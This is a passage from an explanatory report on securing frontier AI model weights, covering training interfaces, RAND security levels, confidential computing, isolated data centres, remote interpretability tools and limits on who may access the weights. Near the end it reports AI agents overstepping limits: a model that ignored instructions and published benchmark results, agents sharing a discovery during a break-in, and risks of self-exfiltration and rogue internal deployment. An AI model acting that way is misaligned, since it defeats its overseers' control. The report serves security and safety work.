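Researchers may also resist an interface if it slows them down. Tinker's delay comes more from how it shares machines than from the network. According to Thinking Machines' *Under the Hood* page, a pool of machines trains many users' LoRAs in fixed cycles, so a request that arrives just after a cycle begins has to wait for the next one.

A script that sends forward_backward and waits for the result before sending optim_step uses three cycles per update. If it sends both calls at once, they share a cycle, and if it also submits the next batch early, each update takes only one cycle. In reinforcement learning, submitting early means using answers from a slightly outdated version of the policy model. The ratio of probabilities in the loss corrects for this.

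Small experiments gain the least, because a small batch takes as long as a large one. Custom losses are slower too. Thinking Machines says they take 1.5 times the computation and up to three times as long. With LoRA, a forward pass and a backward pass each use the layer's weights once, ignoring the small tables A and B. The extra forward pass for a custom loss therefore raises the work from two units to three, which accounts for the 1.5.

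Full fine-tuning takes three units of computation even with a built-in loss, because the server must also calculate a gradient for every original weight. An ordinary LoRA update therefore takes about two-thirds as much computation, and one with a custom loss takes about as much as full fine-tuning with a built-in loss. LoRA also saves memory. Thinking Machines estimates that full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many chips as running the same model, while LoRA needs only slightly more chips than running it.

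The largest saving comes from combining users. Suppose ten researchers each want to train on 100 answers at a time, and one group of machines holding a 1-terabyte model can process 1,000 per cycle. If each researcher had a separate group, they would need ten copies of the model and leave 90% of the capacity idle. With LoRA, all ten can share one copy and use the group's full capacity. Sharing is also safer, because the developer has to approve and guard one copy under SL3 instead of ten.

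Redwood Research's post leaves open whether such an interface is more or less efficient overall. The post predicts that AI research agents will put more effort into saving computation, so they may want the freedom to rewrite the training code. Sharing machines gives the interface an advantage when many people run small or medium-sized experiments on the same model, but it doesn't help a single run large enough to fill the machines by itself, such as the final training of a new frontier model.

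The calls also work without LoRA, and Fireworks AI and Together AI let customers train all of a model's weights. The ten researchers still can't read the weights, but they can no longer share one copy of the model, because each of them is changing all of its weights. The developer then has to guard ten terabyte-sized models and needs machines for each.

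## Can hardware enforce limits on access?

A training interface protects the weights only while the server software behind it works as intended. Anyone who takes control of the server through a flaw in that software can read the weights and change any limit set only in software. RAND accepts some of this risk at SL3, which is meant to stop criminals and insiders. SL4 and above are meant to defend against states, and at those levels RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at security-critical points.

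### Why software is not enough against states

States can stockpile zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker doesn't know about and so has had zero days to fix. RAND gives market prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million each, so an SL4 attacker with a budget of $10 million could buy four even at the top price. Some states don't need to buy them. Chinese law, for example, requires people who find such flaws to tell the state before they tell the maker. An earlier RAND study found that zero-days also last, with a median of five years between one party discovering a flaw and someone else discovering it.

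RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. If an attacker has an even chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them is 25% with two layers, 6% with four and 0.4% with eight, provided the layers fail independently. Four security programs on the same operating system may all fail if an attacker compromises that system. A physical limit adds a layer that doesn't share the software's flaws.

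### Slow cables and separate storage

At SL4, the developer keeps weights only in protected sites that are physically separate from everything else. A site can be a single server or a whole data centre. The hardware limits how much data can leave, for instance through cables with low bandwidth. RAND's example limit of 5% of the weights a year comes to 50 gigabytes for a 1-terabyte model, or

50,000,000,000 × 8 / 31,536,000 ≈ 12,700 bits per second

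which is slower than a dial-up modem of the late 1990s. An ordinary gigabit cable could carry nearly 79,000 times as much, so the developer needs a deliberately slow connection. A serial link at the old standard speed of 9,600 bits per second would do, since it can carry at most 38 gigabytes a year.

At 50 gigabytes a year, a thief would need five years to steal all the weights at 4 bits each, or 15 months to steal a quarter of them. RAND says the right limit needs more research. An intruder on the network can't raise the limit, because that would require entering a guarded site and replacing the cable.

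RAND adds several other physical measures. All traffic passes through simple, specialised chips that can't run arbitrary programs and accept only requests to run the model or, if necessary, train it. Engineers remove cameras, speakers and wireless parts, and can fill USB ports with glue. Activity logs travel over a one-way link to a separate network, where an intruder can't edit them. To test the isolation, the developer runs a program on site that keeps trying to copy itself to the internet. RAND suspects that standard cloud services couldn't meet these requirements.

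A slow network cable doesn't stop someone from walking out with a disk, or an administrator from reading the weights from a machine's memory. Encryption protects the weights on a stolen disk, but weights in memory are harder to protect because a computer normally has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them.

### Confidential computing, step by step

Confidential computing means running a program in a hardware-protected area whose contents even the machine's operator should not be able to read. RAND includes it in SL4. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe a system that combines protected areas on Intel processors with a protected mode on NVIDIA's B200 chips. A developer could use such a system as follows:

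1. The developer encrypts the weights and stores the key in a separate key service.
2. The processor creates a protected area and encrypts its memory with keys that the machine's main operating system never has. The GPU, the chip that does most of the model's calculations, starts in its own protected mode, and the hardware encrypts data travelling between the chips.
3. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that can be traced back to the manufacturer. The GPU signs a similar report on its own firmware and settings. This is attestation, proof of which code is running and on what hardware.
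4. The key service checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved programs. If everything matches, it sends the key in a form that only this protected area can open.
5. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected area, runs the model and sends out the answers.

If an administrator changes the program to save the decrypted weights to a disk, the program's fingerprint changes and the key service withholds the key, so the altered program can't decrypt the weights. RAND's version is stricter because it requires the key to originate inside the protected area and never leave it.

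A white paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) sets out a design for running models this way. It covers both AI chips with built-in protection and chips that rely on a link to a protected area on the processor.

For a developer that runs its own machines, hardware enforcement mainly moves trust from administrators to the people who approve code. In Nevo's example of 50 employees with access to the weights, the chance of a leak was about 64%. If instead five equally trustworthy people can approve programs and every approval takes two of them, the chance that at least two are willing to leak is about 0.4%. But this assumes an honest approver would recognise a program that leaks the weights, and a hidden leak can be very hard to spot. RAND also requires a wait of at least 24 hours before approval of any change to the code that handles the weights, to give others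 time to object.

### What confidential computing does not stop

Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that it is safe. If the approved code has a flaw that leaks weights, the hardware will protect that code like any other. RAND therefore wants the protected area to run only audited code that can output nothing except the model's answers.

Several operations that are harmless alone can leak data when combined, so auditing each one separately isn't enough. Thiergart and colleagues found that current AI chips have no defence against this, but they see promise in two remedies. A chip's firmware could check that operations run in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Or the developer could merge many operations into larger blocks and verify that these don't leak data, alone or in combination.

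Physical attacks are a bigger gap. RAND's first condition for confidential computing at SL4 is that it resist them, which no GPU version did in 2024. According to Thiergart and colleagues, commercial chip makers still excluded physical attacks from their security claims in 2026. Confidential computing as sold today therefore doesn't meet this condition, and the developer still needs guards and locked rooms.

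The GPU's protection also depends on the processor's. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's system, explains that the processor's protected area holds all the sensitive code and data before they reach the GPU and fully controls the GPU's configuration. Someone who breaks into that area may not need to attack the GPU. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites several published attacks on Intel's and AMD's protected areas, including physical attacks and side-channel attacks, which use indirect clues such as timing.

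It is less clear how safe the weights are once they are in the GPU's memory. Asad and Grunseid write that the weights stay encrypted there, but *CloakLM* (2026) argues that confidential computing protects data in transit without making it harder to reconstruct a model from weights already in the chip's memory. It proposes scattering the weights in memory so that a raw copy is hard to reassemble. Neither source settles the question, because Asad and Grunseid assumed the hardware was secure and *CloakLM* presents its own remedy for the problem it describes.

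### The cost in speed

In 2024 RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next strategic step, but RAND described it as not yet ready for production. Companies can now rent it. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) mentions that Google Cloud supports it on NVIDIA's H100 chips, and tests models with 7 and 30 billion weights on a single chip. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked it fourth in importance among areas for work on AI security.

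Asad and Grunseid, who work at a company called Confidential.ai, measured the slowdown on a machine with eight B200 chips by running the same jobs with the protection on and off:

| Job | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Running a 229-billion-weight model on four chips | about 1.5% |
| Running the same model on eight chips | about 3% |
| Running models with poorly suited software or settings | 30–40% |
| Training on eight chips | 10–13% |

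The delays come from encrypted communication, including every instruction the processor sends to the GPU. The calculations don't slow down. In one test, generating a token took 181 instructions, and protection made this step take 2.41 times as long. When the software recorded the instructions once and sent them as a bundle, the step took only 1.04 times as long.

Encryption slows training because the chips constantly exchange data, and encrypting that data is harder to avoid. A 10% penalty would add about $20 million to a training run that costs $200 million in computing. The penalty could be larger for a frontier model, which trains on many thousands of chips in many machines. Asad and Grunseid measured only one machine, and they expect traffic between machines to be harder to handle.

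Protection also disables some of the tools engineers use to make models faster. Precise timers are unreliable, and detailed profiling of GPU programs doesn't work because it could reveal protected memory. Engineers could do much of this work on an unprotected machine with random numbers in place of the weights, since a model's speed depends mostly on its size and layout.

### SL5: isolated networks and sealed devices

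SL5 allows two ways to store weights. One is a completely isolated network. Data can leave it only on encrypted storage devices, and only after several people approve the transfer. Each device's capacity must be at most 1% of the size of the weights, or 10 gigabytes for a 1-terabyte model. This limit permits DVDs but rules out ordinary Blu-ray discs.

RAND allows up to 50 gigabytes a month to leave the network, or 600 gigabytes a year. For a 1-terabyte model, that is 12 times its SL4 example, and a thief could remove a 4-bit copy in five months. The monthly cap is weak by itself for a model of that size, so security depends on the people who inspect outgoing data. They would have to recognise weights disguised as research results.

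The other option resembles a hardware security module (HSM), a sealed device that uses secret keys without releasing them. Organisations that vouch for the identity of websites protect their most important keys this way. RAND proposes a version that holds the model's weights. It could run and fine-tune the model but not output the weights, and the hardware would restrict which loss functions could be used so that nobody could extract the weights through training requests. An enclosure would protect it from physical attack. RAND asks for "Security Level 6" of the US standard FIPS 140-3, which has only four levels, so the intended strength is unclear.

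In its 2024 report, RAND considered hardware devices that enforce access limits far more robust than the other approaches, because even a group of employees could reach the weights only through a few fixed functions. It expected developers to use such devices for all models in production, which can't run on a completely isolated network. But it knew of no existing device, and many design questions remained, including how to synchronise weights between chips during training. Two years later, the leaders whom Gekker and colleagues consulted listed a "tamper-proof secure weight module" as work still to be done, ranking it eighth in importance.

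### RAND's secure inference data centres

The isolated centres that RAND proposed in *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* in August 2026 are SL5 facilities built around three techniques:

- **Partitioning** divides the system into separate parts, so that a break-in at one doesn't expose the rest. For example, the part that receives users' requests need not have any access to the weights.
- **Data diodes** are links that can physically carry data in only one direction. An optical one has a light source at one end and a sensor at the other. On an ordinary connection, an attacker who can send something in can usually get a reply back the same way.
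- **Formal verification** is a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs that someone tried. RAND applies it to the rules for communication between the parts.

Each technique leaves a gap. A diode that carries answers out could also carry weights out, so the facility still needs a limit on output. A proof is only as good as its specification, and it does not cover a chip that someone has tampered with.

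In 2024 RAND said that SL5 was not yet achievable. The new design avoids many of the difficulties by doing much less, and it has few features, which makes it easier to verify. RAND recommends starting work on detailed designs and prototypes, so the feasibility of such centres still has to be tested in practice.

A similar design could suit a reward model, although RAND doesn't discuss this. The scoring software rarely changes, and answers could enter through one diode while scores leave through another. If the hardware let out only 4 kilobytes every six minutes, enough for the scores in the earlier example, a 4-bit copy of a reward model with 7 billion weights would take almost ten years to leave.

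### Do these designs allow training and research?

RAND's new data centres are for finished models. Other designs allow more:

| Design | Permitted work with the weights | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| SL4 protected site | Running the model, and training if necessary | Simple requests only, with a hardware cap on output |
| SL5 isolated network | Training and research | Work on site, approval for anything that leaves |
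| SL5 sealed device | Running and fine-tuning the model | Fixed functions and a limited choice of loss |
| Weight Enclave (Thiergart and colleagues) | Training, fine-tuning, running and interpretability research | Approved and signed programs only |
| Secure inference data centre | Running a finished model | Fixed software and few connections |

Training can work with a hardware cap on data transfer if all the machines are on the same side of it, because the cap doesn't apply to the weight updates they exchange. Sending a single 1-terabyte update across a boundary limited to 50 gigabytes a year would take 20 years.

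Hardware limits are harder to apply to research because researchers keep changing their code. Every edit gives a program a new fingerprint, which someone has to approve before the program can read the weights. If each approval took 24 hours, 20 successive small corrections that might otherwise take an afternoon would take nearly three weeks. The developer could instead approve one flexible program that accepts many different commands, but the security team would then have to work out what those commands could reveal in combination. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such checks are feasible for training, fine-tuning and interpretability research.

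Suitable chips may not be available in time. Security features take years to develop, and an AI developer that wants them has to approach chip makers before the design is final. Data centres are also hard to change once they are built. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that companies are rushing to build AI data centres that are not on track to withstand advanced attacks by states.

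## Which research still needs direct access, and what do restrictions cost?

Requiring signed programs and limiting connection speeds most hinder people who rewrite their code many times a day. How much these restrictions hinder a developer depends on how many of its staff need to work this way with the weights of its best models, which may be far fewer than can open those weights now.

### Research sorted by the access it needs

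Buck Shlegeris, who wrote Redwood Research's post on Tinker, sorted research at frontier companies by whether it needs close access to "dangerous" weights, by which he meant the weights of models more capable than any available in October 2025. The table follows his list and adds evaluation.

| Work | What the researcher has to do | Which model will serve |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting and evaluation | Send text, read the answers and sometimes their probabilities | The finished model, through an ordinary interface |
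| Fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning | Choose the data, the scores and the loss | The finished model, through a training interface |
| Performance engineering | Rewrite the code that runs the model | Usually an early checkpoint |
| Pretraining and new optimisers (the algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes) | Control every step of training | Mostly small models |
| Quantisation | Read the weights and store them with fewer digits | An early checkpoint at first, perhaps the finished model later |
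| Interpretability | Read and change the model's internal numbers | Often the finished model |

Evaluation is the easiest kind of research to restrict. Shlegeris says researchers are already "thrilled" to send prompts to a central server instead of running the model themselves. Some evaluations also need probabilities, because sampled text alone can miss rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, a tester who samples 1,000 answers has less than a 10% chance of seeing it. An interface that returns the probability of a chosen answer shows the risk immediately. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) makes the same case for outside scientists.

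Shlegeris thinks a training interface can support most research on reinforcement learning algorithms, on new training environments, and on how training affects a model's personality. Performance engineers need more freedom, but a model's speed depends mostly on its size and layout, so they can usually work with an early checkpoint that is not worth stealing. If the model is a mixture of experts, a checkpoint is better than random weights because the trained weights determine how much each expert is used.

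It is unclear whether quantisation research needs direct access, and Shlegeris marks it with a "maybe". If nearly all the weights in a table lie between −0.1 and 0.1, the 16 values of a 4-bit format, spread evenly over that range, are about 0.013 apart. But if one weight equals 1, the range has to stretch from −1 to 1, so the values are about 0.13 apart and every ordinary weight rounds to one of only two values. Real methods can work around this, but how well they do so depends on which extreme values a model has, and an early checkpoint may not have the same ones as the final model.

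Pretraining researchers mostly experiment on small models. Shlegeris adds that if much of a model's ability turns out to come from reinforcement learning, the pretrained model "might not even be that scary". This is less reassuring about theft than about misuse, because the pretrained model is the most expensive part to reproduce and a capable thief could do the reinforcement learning.

His list leaves out the engineers who keep large training runs going. When the loss suddenly jumps weeks into a run, they have to find out why, and a small model may not reproduce the fault. They may need to inspect the actual weights and gradients quickly, while thousands of chips sit idle.

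Shlegeris calls interpretability the main kind of research that needs close access to frontier weights. Small models are good for developing methods, but a company that wants to know whether its newest model is hiding something has to examine that model.

In several of these cases, a program has to read the weights, but the researcher needs only the results. A quantisation method can run on the server, leave the smaller copy there and report its test scores. Research on how training data shapes behaviour often needs gradients. One common method compares the gradient from a training example with the gradient from the answer being studied. Each gradient contains as many numbers as the model has weights, but the researcher needs only the result of the comparison, which is a single number.

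Even research that reads raw weights can be done without the weights leaving the server. *Weight Oracles* (2026) explores whether a language model can learn to read another network's weights and work out what that network has learned to do, without running it. An interface that hides the weights from all code could not support this research. But the model doing the reading could run on the same server as the network it reads, and send out a paragraph describing that network.

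### Why popular interpretability software breaks the rules

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Much interpretability research consists of recording activations, or changing them to see what happens. In activation patching, for example, a researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activations at one layer, then inserts them into a second run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now continues with "Paris", that layer probably carries the information about which landmark the sentence mentions.

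The usual tools for this are free programs such as TransformerLens, pyvene and baukit. Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025) point out in *eDIF* that all of them require researchers to host the model themselves. The software loads the weights into the Python session where the researcher types commands, so one short command can print any weight or save them all to a file.

RAND says that popular interpretability and debugging software satisfies none of its three alternatives. Interpretability software lets researchers call any function, so the security team cannot certify a short list of safe ones. An ordinary research machine also has no limit on how much data it sends out, and it isn't in a guarded room. Debuggers have the same problem because they are designed to show the programmer whatever is in memory.

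The problem is where the software runs. The same copy of TransformerLens would comply with alternative B if it ran on a server with an output cap, and with alternative C if it ran in an isolated room. Only certified functions would require a different kind of tool.

### Running interpretability code remotely

Moving the model to a server does not by itself protect the weights. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the tool that Anthropic used at the time for essentially all its interpretability work. A researcher started a server that held the model, connected to it from a notebook and sent it Python functions to run at chosen points in the network. Researchers still had direct access to the model, because the server accepted any code and had a command that returned the weights, which they could also download from storage.

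NNsight, a free program from a group led from Northeastern University in Boston, restricts what the researcher sends. It works with the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service that runs large open-weight models for academics. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe the process:

1. The researcher's computer downloads a skeleton of the model, with the names and sizes of its parts but no weights.
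2. The researcher writes an experiment in ordinary code. NNsight records the operations without carrying them out, and arranges them in an "intervention graph" that shows where each one reads from the model or changes it.
3. NNsight sends the graph to the server as text.
4. The server inserts the operations into the model's own calculation and runs the two together.
5. The researcher gets back only the values that they marked for saving.

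One of their examples, lightly adapted here, forces three numbers inside the 17th block of an 8-billion-weight Llama model (the code counts from zero) to a high value, which makes the model continue with "lie" where it would have written "truth":

```python
part = model.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj

with model.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    part.input[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10
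    result = model.output.save()
```

How much comes back depends on the last line. As written, it saves a score for every token in the model's vocabulary at every position in the prompt. With about 128,000 possible tokens, five positions and two bytes per score, that is

128,000 × 5 × 2 = 1,280,000 bytes

or 1.3 megabytes. The researcher then picks out the highest score at the last position and throws the rest away. If the server did the picking, it could return a single 4-byte number. Under the allowance of 17 megabytes a month calculated earlier, the wasteful version would run 13 times and the frugal one about four million times.

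NDIF would need changes before it could hold secret weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that users work with a copy of the parameters and can't directly access the originals. This stops one person's experiment from spoiling another's but doesn't keep the weights secret. Secrecy wasn't needed because anyone with the right permission can download these models anyway. If the developer wanted to protect the architecture, NDIF would also have to remove the skeleton or at least hide its real dimensions.

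A graph made of known operations is easier to check than arbitrary Python. A security team could reject any graph that reads weights directly and limit the size of every saved value. These checks would not be enough for alternative A, because a series of permitted measurements can reveal weights indirectly, so an interpretability service also needs an output cap.

The cap would hurt less than it seems to, because sending less data also makes experiments faster. Elhage and colleagues give the example of finding the texts that most strongly activate each neuron. Suppose a researcher runs a million texts of 100 tokens each through a model and studies a layer with 10,000 neurons. Exporting every activation at two bytes each would mean moving

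1,000,000 × 100 × 10,000 × 2 = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes

or 2 terabytes, twice the size of the imagined 1-terabyte model. If the server keeps a running list of the ten strongest examples for each neuron, at 8 bytes an entry, the result is 800 kilobytes. Elhage and colleagues kept such lists on the server for speed, since returning all the activations would have been "orders of magnitude slower".

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with Petals, which sends activations to the researcher's computer to be edited and sent back. The two were about equally fast at simply running a model, but NDIF was much faster at activation patching.

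Researchers who don't yet know what to look for want to browse the raw activations, and no summary can replace that. They could browse on a screen inside an isolated room. They could also train tools such as sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into recognisable concepts, on the server next to the model. The eDIF trial lacked built-in support for this kind of training, and participants wanted it.

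Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that commercial developers could adopt their design while keeping their weights secret. Their paper on NNsight and NDIF shows that researchers can express their experiments in the form this design requires, but it does not test how safely the design protects a secret model.

### How many people should have access?

At SL2, RAND allows the whole relevant development team to access the weights. At SL3, at most 100 people may run arbitrary code under an output cap, at most 50 may use an isolated network, and at most 20 may make copies. Each must have a concrete need and renew their permissions periodically. Staff with access to the weights also undergo extensive screening every six months.

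Some of RAND's experts wanted access cut to the low tens of people, and others rejected such a cut, but they may have had different kinds of access in mind. RAND's limit for people who can make a full copy of the weights is already 20. The 100 people under an output cap can run code that reads the weights, but each can take away only a little data.

Nevo's calculation from the start of this reference shows what the numbers are worth. It gives the chance that at least one person in a group would leak the weights:

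| People with access | If each is 98% trustworthy | If each is 99.9% trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 2% |
| 50 | 64% | 5% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% |

Under the pessimistic assumption, even 20 people are too many, while under the optimistic one, cutting access from 100 people to 20 lowers the risk by eight percentage points. Those who called for limiting access to the low tens of people are right that headcount matters, but the table's figures rest on the assumption that anyone willing to leak the weights can do so. An output cap makes leaking harder for all 100 people without taking away anyone's job.

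The count of people with access also has to include those who do no research, whom a company could overlook even if it cut its list of researchers to 20. RAND's experts warned of "break glass" access, which means emergency or administrative permissions that bypass the normal defences. Holders can include operations staff and people in legal departments, some of whom are easier to deceive than an engineer.

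It is unclear how far companies are from these limits. In October 2025, Shlegeris guessed that 90% of fine-tuning researchers at frontier developers have scripts that run beside the weights, but he was writing from outside those companies and gives no data. He also thinks it plausible that most research and engineering there, "perhaps the vast majority", could be done without such access to powerful models.

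If both are right, a developer with 500 researchers who fine-tune models would today have 450 with access to the weights, more than four times RAND's limit for output-capped use. Shlegeris says it would still be "a big win" if 10% of researchers kept direct access. Here that would be 50 people, which is RAND's limit for the isolated network. At a developer with 1,000 such researchers, 10% would be twice that limit.

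The weakness in this argument is that Shlegeris sorts projects, while companies give permissions to people. A researcher who trains a model through an interface may later want to inspect its internals to see why it behaves oddly. If most researchers do this once a month, most of them need direct access at some point, even though little of their work requires it. Temporary permissions would help, and RAND's rule against persistent access supports this approach. Few people could then have access on any given day, although the number who have had it at some time would keep growing.

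### What do restrictions cost?

The most obvious cost is delay. Under SL3, nobody can carry out a sensitive action immediately. Security staff have to review it first, which RAND admits may take a significant time. The eDIF trial gives a sense of the load. It had only 16 researchers, yet on its busiest day the server received over 700 requests. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each, that day's work would take

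700 × 5 / 60 ≈ 58 hours

or more than seven people's full working day. Reviewing every experiment by hand is therefore out of the question. A developer would have to approve types of operation in advance, check requests automatically and have people inspect a sample, as RAND suggests for monitoring.

Lost flexibility is harder to quantify. An isolated network cuts engineers off from documentation, code libraries, colleagues' messages and AI assistants. Losing the assistants matters more as they improve. Unlike most organisations, AI developers can install their own models inside the network, but each installation is another copy to protect.

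*Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a post for chief information security officers, recommends finding such problems before they disrupt work. A company planning an isolated network could record, with consent, which websites its engineers use and find a substitute for each one, such as a downloaded copy of Wikipedia. A secure tool for using the weights has to meet engineers' needs, so the company should give them a rough version and improve it with their feedback.

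If the approved tool is bad, people will work around it. A researcher with a deadline may keep an old copy of the weights on a forgotten server, or have a colleague approve code that neither of them has read. The rules were meant partly to prevent such extra copies, so a rule that is too strict can leave the weights less safe. RAND wants software to enforce the rules wherever possible, and warns in particular against functions that let someone force a code change through without approval. That prevents some workarounds, but makes it even more important that the approved tool works well.

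A restriction can also have benefits that partly offset its drawbacks. In *Activating ASL-3 Protections* (May 2025), Anthropic says that limiting outgoing data forced it to learn how data flowed out of its internal systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

Interpretability is largely safety research, so limits on direct access may hinder safety teams more than the people who train models to be more useful. If a company has 50 places on its isolated network and 80 applicants, it may favour people working on its next product. Safety researchers might then study older and weaker models, and miss problems that appear only in the newest one. Academics already face a similar limit because they lack hardware and expertise. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 used models scoring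 below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns 25%. Much better open-weight models were available by then.

Not all safety research would lose out. Shlegeris expects Tinker to lead to more safety papers that use reinforcement learning on large models, because it handles the engineering for researchers. Inside a company, a well-made interface could do the same for a small safety team without its own engineers. A developer could also reserve places on the isolated network for safety work, so that safety researchers do not have to compete with product teams for access.

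The best measurements of how restrictions hinder research would compare the same researchers on the same hardware, with and without the restrictions. The nearest published figures come from academic services. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on models with 125 million to 66 billion weights, and found that working remotely added a roughly constant delay whatever the model's size. The service also keeps models loaded, so researchers don't have to wait for the weights to load into memory. For models with 3 billion weights or more, the remote service was faster.

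Heithoff and colleagues ran the eDIF trial for six weeks in 2025, with researchers from seven European countries and models of up to 70 billion weights. Users complained that downloading activations could take up to 30 minutes and that the server sometimes froze or interrupted their work. But about half estimated that the service saved them 10–30% of their time, another third estimated 30–50%, and one person estimated more than 50%.

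These savings are little evidence of what would happen at a frontier developer. Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few participants gave feedback, and the percentages they report are consistent with as few as six people. The users estimated their own savings, and many lacked comparable hardware, so almost any access to a large model was an improvement. An engineer who already has the weights on a fast machine would instead be giving up direct access.

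Anthropic's experience with Garçon, a remote tool, is a closer comparison. Researchers there chose it even for models small enough to run in a notebook, partly because the server already had the model loaded, so they got a first graph sooner. This suggests that working remotely hinders researchers little. But Garçon imposed no limits, so the experience doesn't show how much a cap or an approval step would hinder them.

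RAND's experts also disagreed. They argued most about the SL4 and SL5 measures likely to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture, and their estimates of both costs and benefits varied widely. RAND expects SL4 to reduce convenience and efficiency much more than SL3 does. Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft forbids interactive coding near the weights, though they say that frontier development needs "productivity-optimised" security standards.

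### AI agents as users of the weights

All these limits are counted in people, but AI models now do some of the research too. According to Transformer, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that the share of its computing power devoted to writing internal AI code had risen a hundredfold in six months. SiliconANGLE reported in August that Anthropic's staff heavily used an unreleased model to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering tasks. If Shlegeris's guess still holds, models now write much of the code that runs alongside the weights.

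If each of the 100 people in RAND's output-capped group ran 20 agents, the group would gain 2,000 users. If each agent had its own quota of 1 gigabyte a month, together they could send out a 250-gigabyte copy of the weights in less than four days. RAND recommends a hard limit on the number of "accounts or identities" with a quota, and the sensible reading is that agents must share the quota of the person they work for.

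Nevo's calculation doesn't work for agents because it treats each user's decision as independent. Two thousand copies of one model have the same weights and may respond to the same situation in the same way. A developer can learn something about all the copies at once by testing the model well, which isn't possible with 2,000 employees. But any flaw in the model is also in every copy, and the July 2026 break-in showed that agents can pass a discovery on to one another. Two-person approval also loses its value if both "people" are copies of the same model.

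Agents add a danger that doesn't depend on weights leaving the company. Anthropic's risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview lists "self-exfiltration" and "persistent rogue internal deployment" as separate routes to harm. In the latter, a model runs on the company's own machines without the company's knowledge or control. An output cap doesn't prevent this, since the weights stay on those machines. A training or inference interface can help, because it logs every request and gives users no way to start a private copy. This may be the interface's main benefit for agents, though it was secondary for human insiders.

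Monitoring can also lapse. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's August report, lists an incident involving unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. A developer that counts only employees would omit those agents from its list of users.

Agents could nonetheless make strict rules easier to follow. They can work inside an isolated network for weeks with every keystroke recorded, which many people would find hard. A researcher outside could ask an agent inside to investigate a layer, and receive a page of findings instead of gigabytes of activations. Fewer people would then need direct access. However, the agent would have that access instead, possibly to its own weights, and the researcher would have to trust its summary or ask a different model to check the work.

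The developer can also withdraw an agent's access at once, but doing so slows the developer's own research. Transformer reports that OpenAI took an internal model out of use in 2026 after the model ignored instructions and published its benchmark results on the code-sharing site GitHub. The company restored it internally after improving its safeguards. An OpenAI employee known online as Roon called it a "well loved system" and said the withdrawal had come "at expense to internal acceleration". Such withdrawals slow a company more when its agents do more of its research.

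## How can outside researchers and evaluators get enough access?

Employees who need to look inside a frontier model can apply for access to the isolated network. Academics and independent evaluators get whatever access the developer offers, usually just sending the model text and reading its answers. This is safest for the weights, but it rules out many of the tests that outsiders want to run.

### From black-box to white-box access

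Evaluators describe their access in terms from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to choose a model's inputs and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next tokens. White-box access covers everything, including the weights, so it is direct access. The paper adds the term "de facto white-box" access for the most generous form of indirect access, in which an evaluator can run any analysis on the model but can't copy its weights. It also adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documents and the results of internal tests.

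Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model is sycophantic, and in particular whether it adjusts its answers on tax policy to suit the user's politics. Each kind of access allows a different test:

| Access | A test it allows |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Ask the same question many times as a conservative and as a liberal, and compare the answers |
| Grey-box | Compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for the two users |
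| De facto white-box | Train a small classifier on the server to guess the user's politics from the model's activations, and get back its accuracy |
| White-box | Do the same on the evaluator's own machine, with a copy of the weights |
| Outside-the-box | Check whether the human comparisons behind the reward model favoured flattery |

If the model says "yes" to one group 50% of the time and to the other 55%, the black-box test needs about 1,600 answers per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, while the grey-box test needs one query per group.

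The classifier example comes from Casper and colleagues. If the classifier can't distinguish conservatives from liberals, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics and so can't tailor its answers to them. That is stronger evidence against sycophancy than a long list of unbiased answers, which covers only the questions someone thought to ask. It isn't proof, because a better classifier might succeed. A successful classifier wouldn't prove sycophancy either, since a model can represent a user's politics without using them in its answers.

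### What researchers asked for in 2023

The proposal for a special research interface goes back to Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. They started from the existing idea of "structured access", in which a developer controls how people interact with a model so that they can't misuse or copy it. They then asked which functions researchers need.

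Bucknall and Trager first examined 66 papers on AI safety. Researchers at private companies wrote 37 of them, and for 26 of those they had internal access to the models they studied. Of the 18 academic papers, only one used internal access, while ten used open models and five used a commercial interface. None of the 19 papers on alignment or the 25 on interpretability relied on a commercial interface alone, but five of the 15 on evaluation did. Bucknall and Trager built the sample from the publications of five AI organisations and papers that cited them, so it probably exaggerates the companies' share of research.

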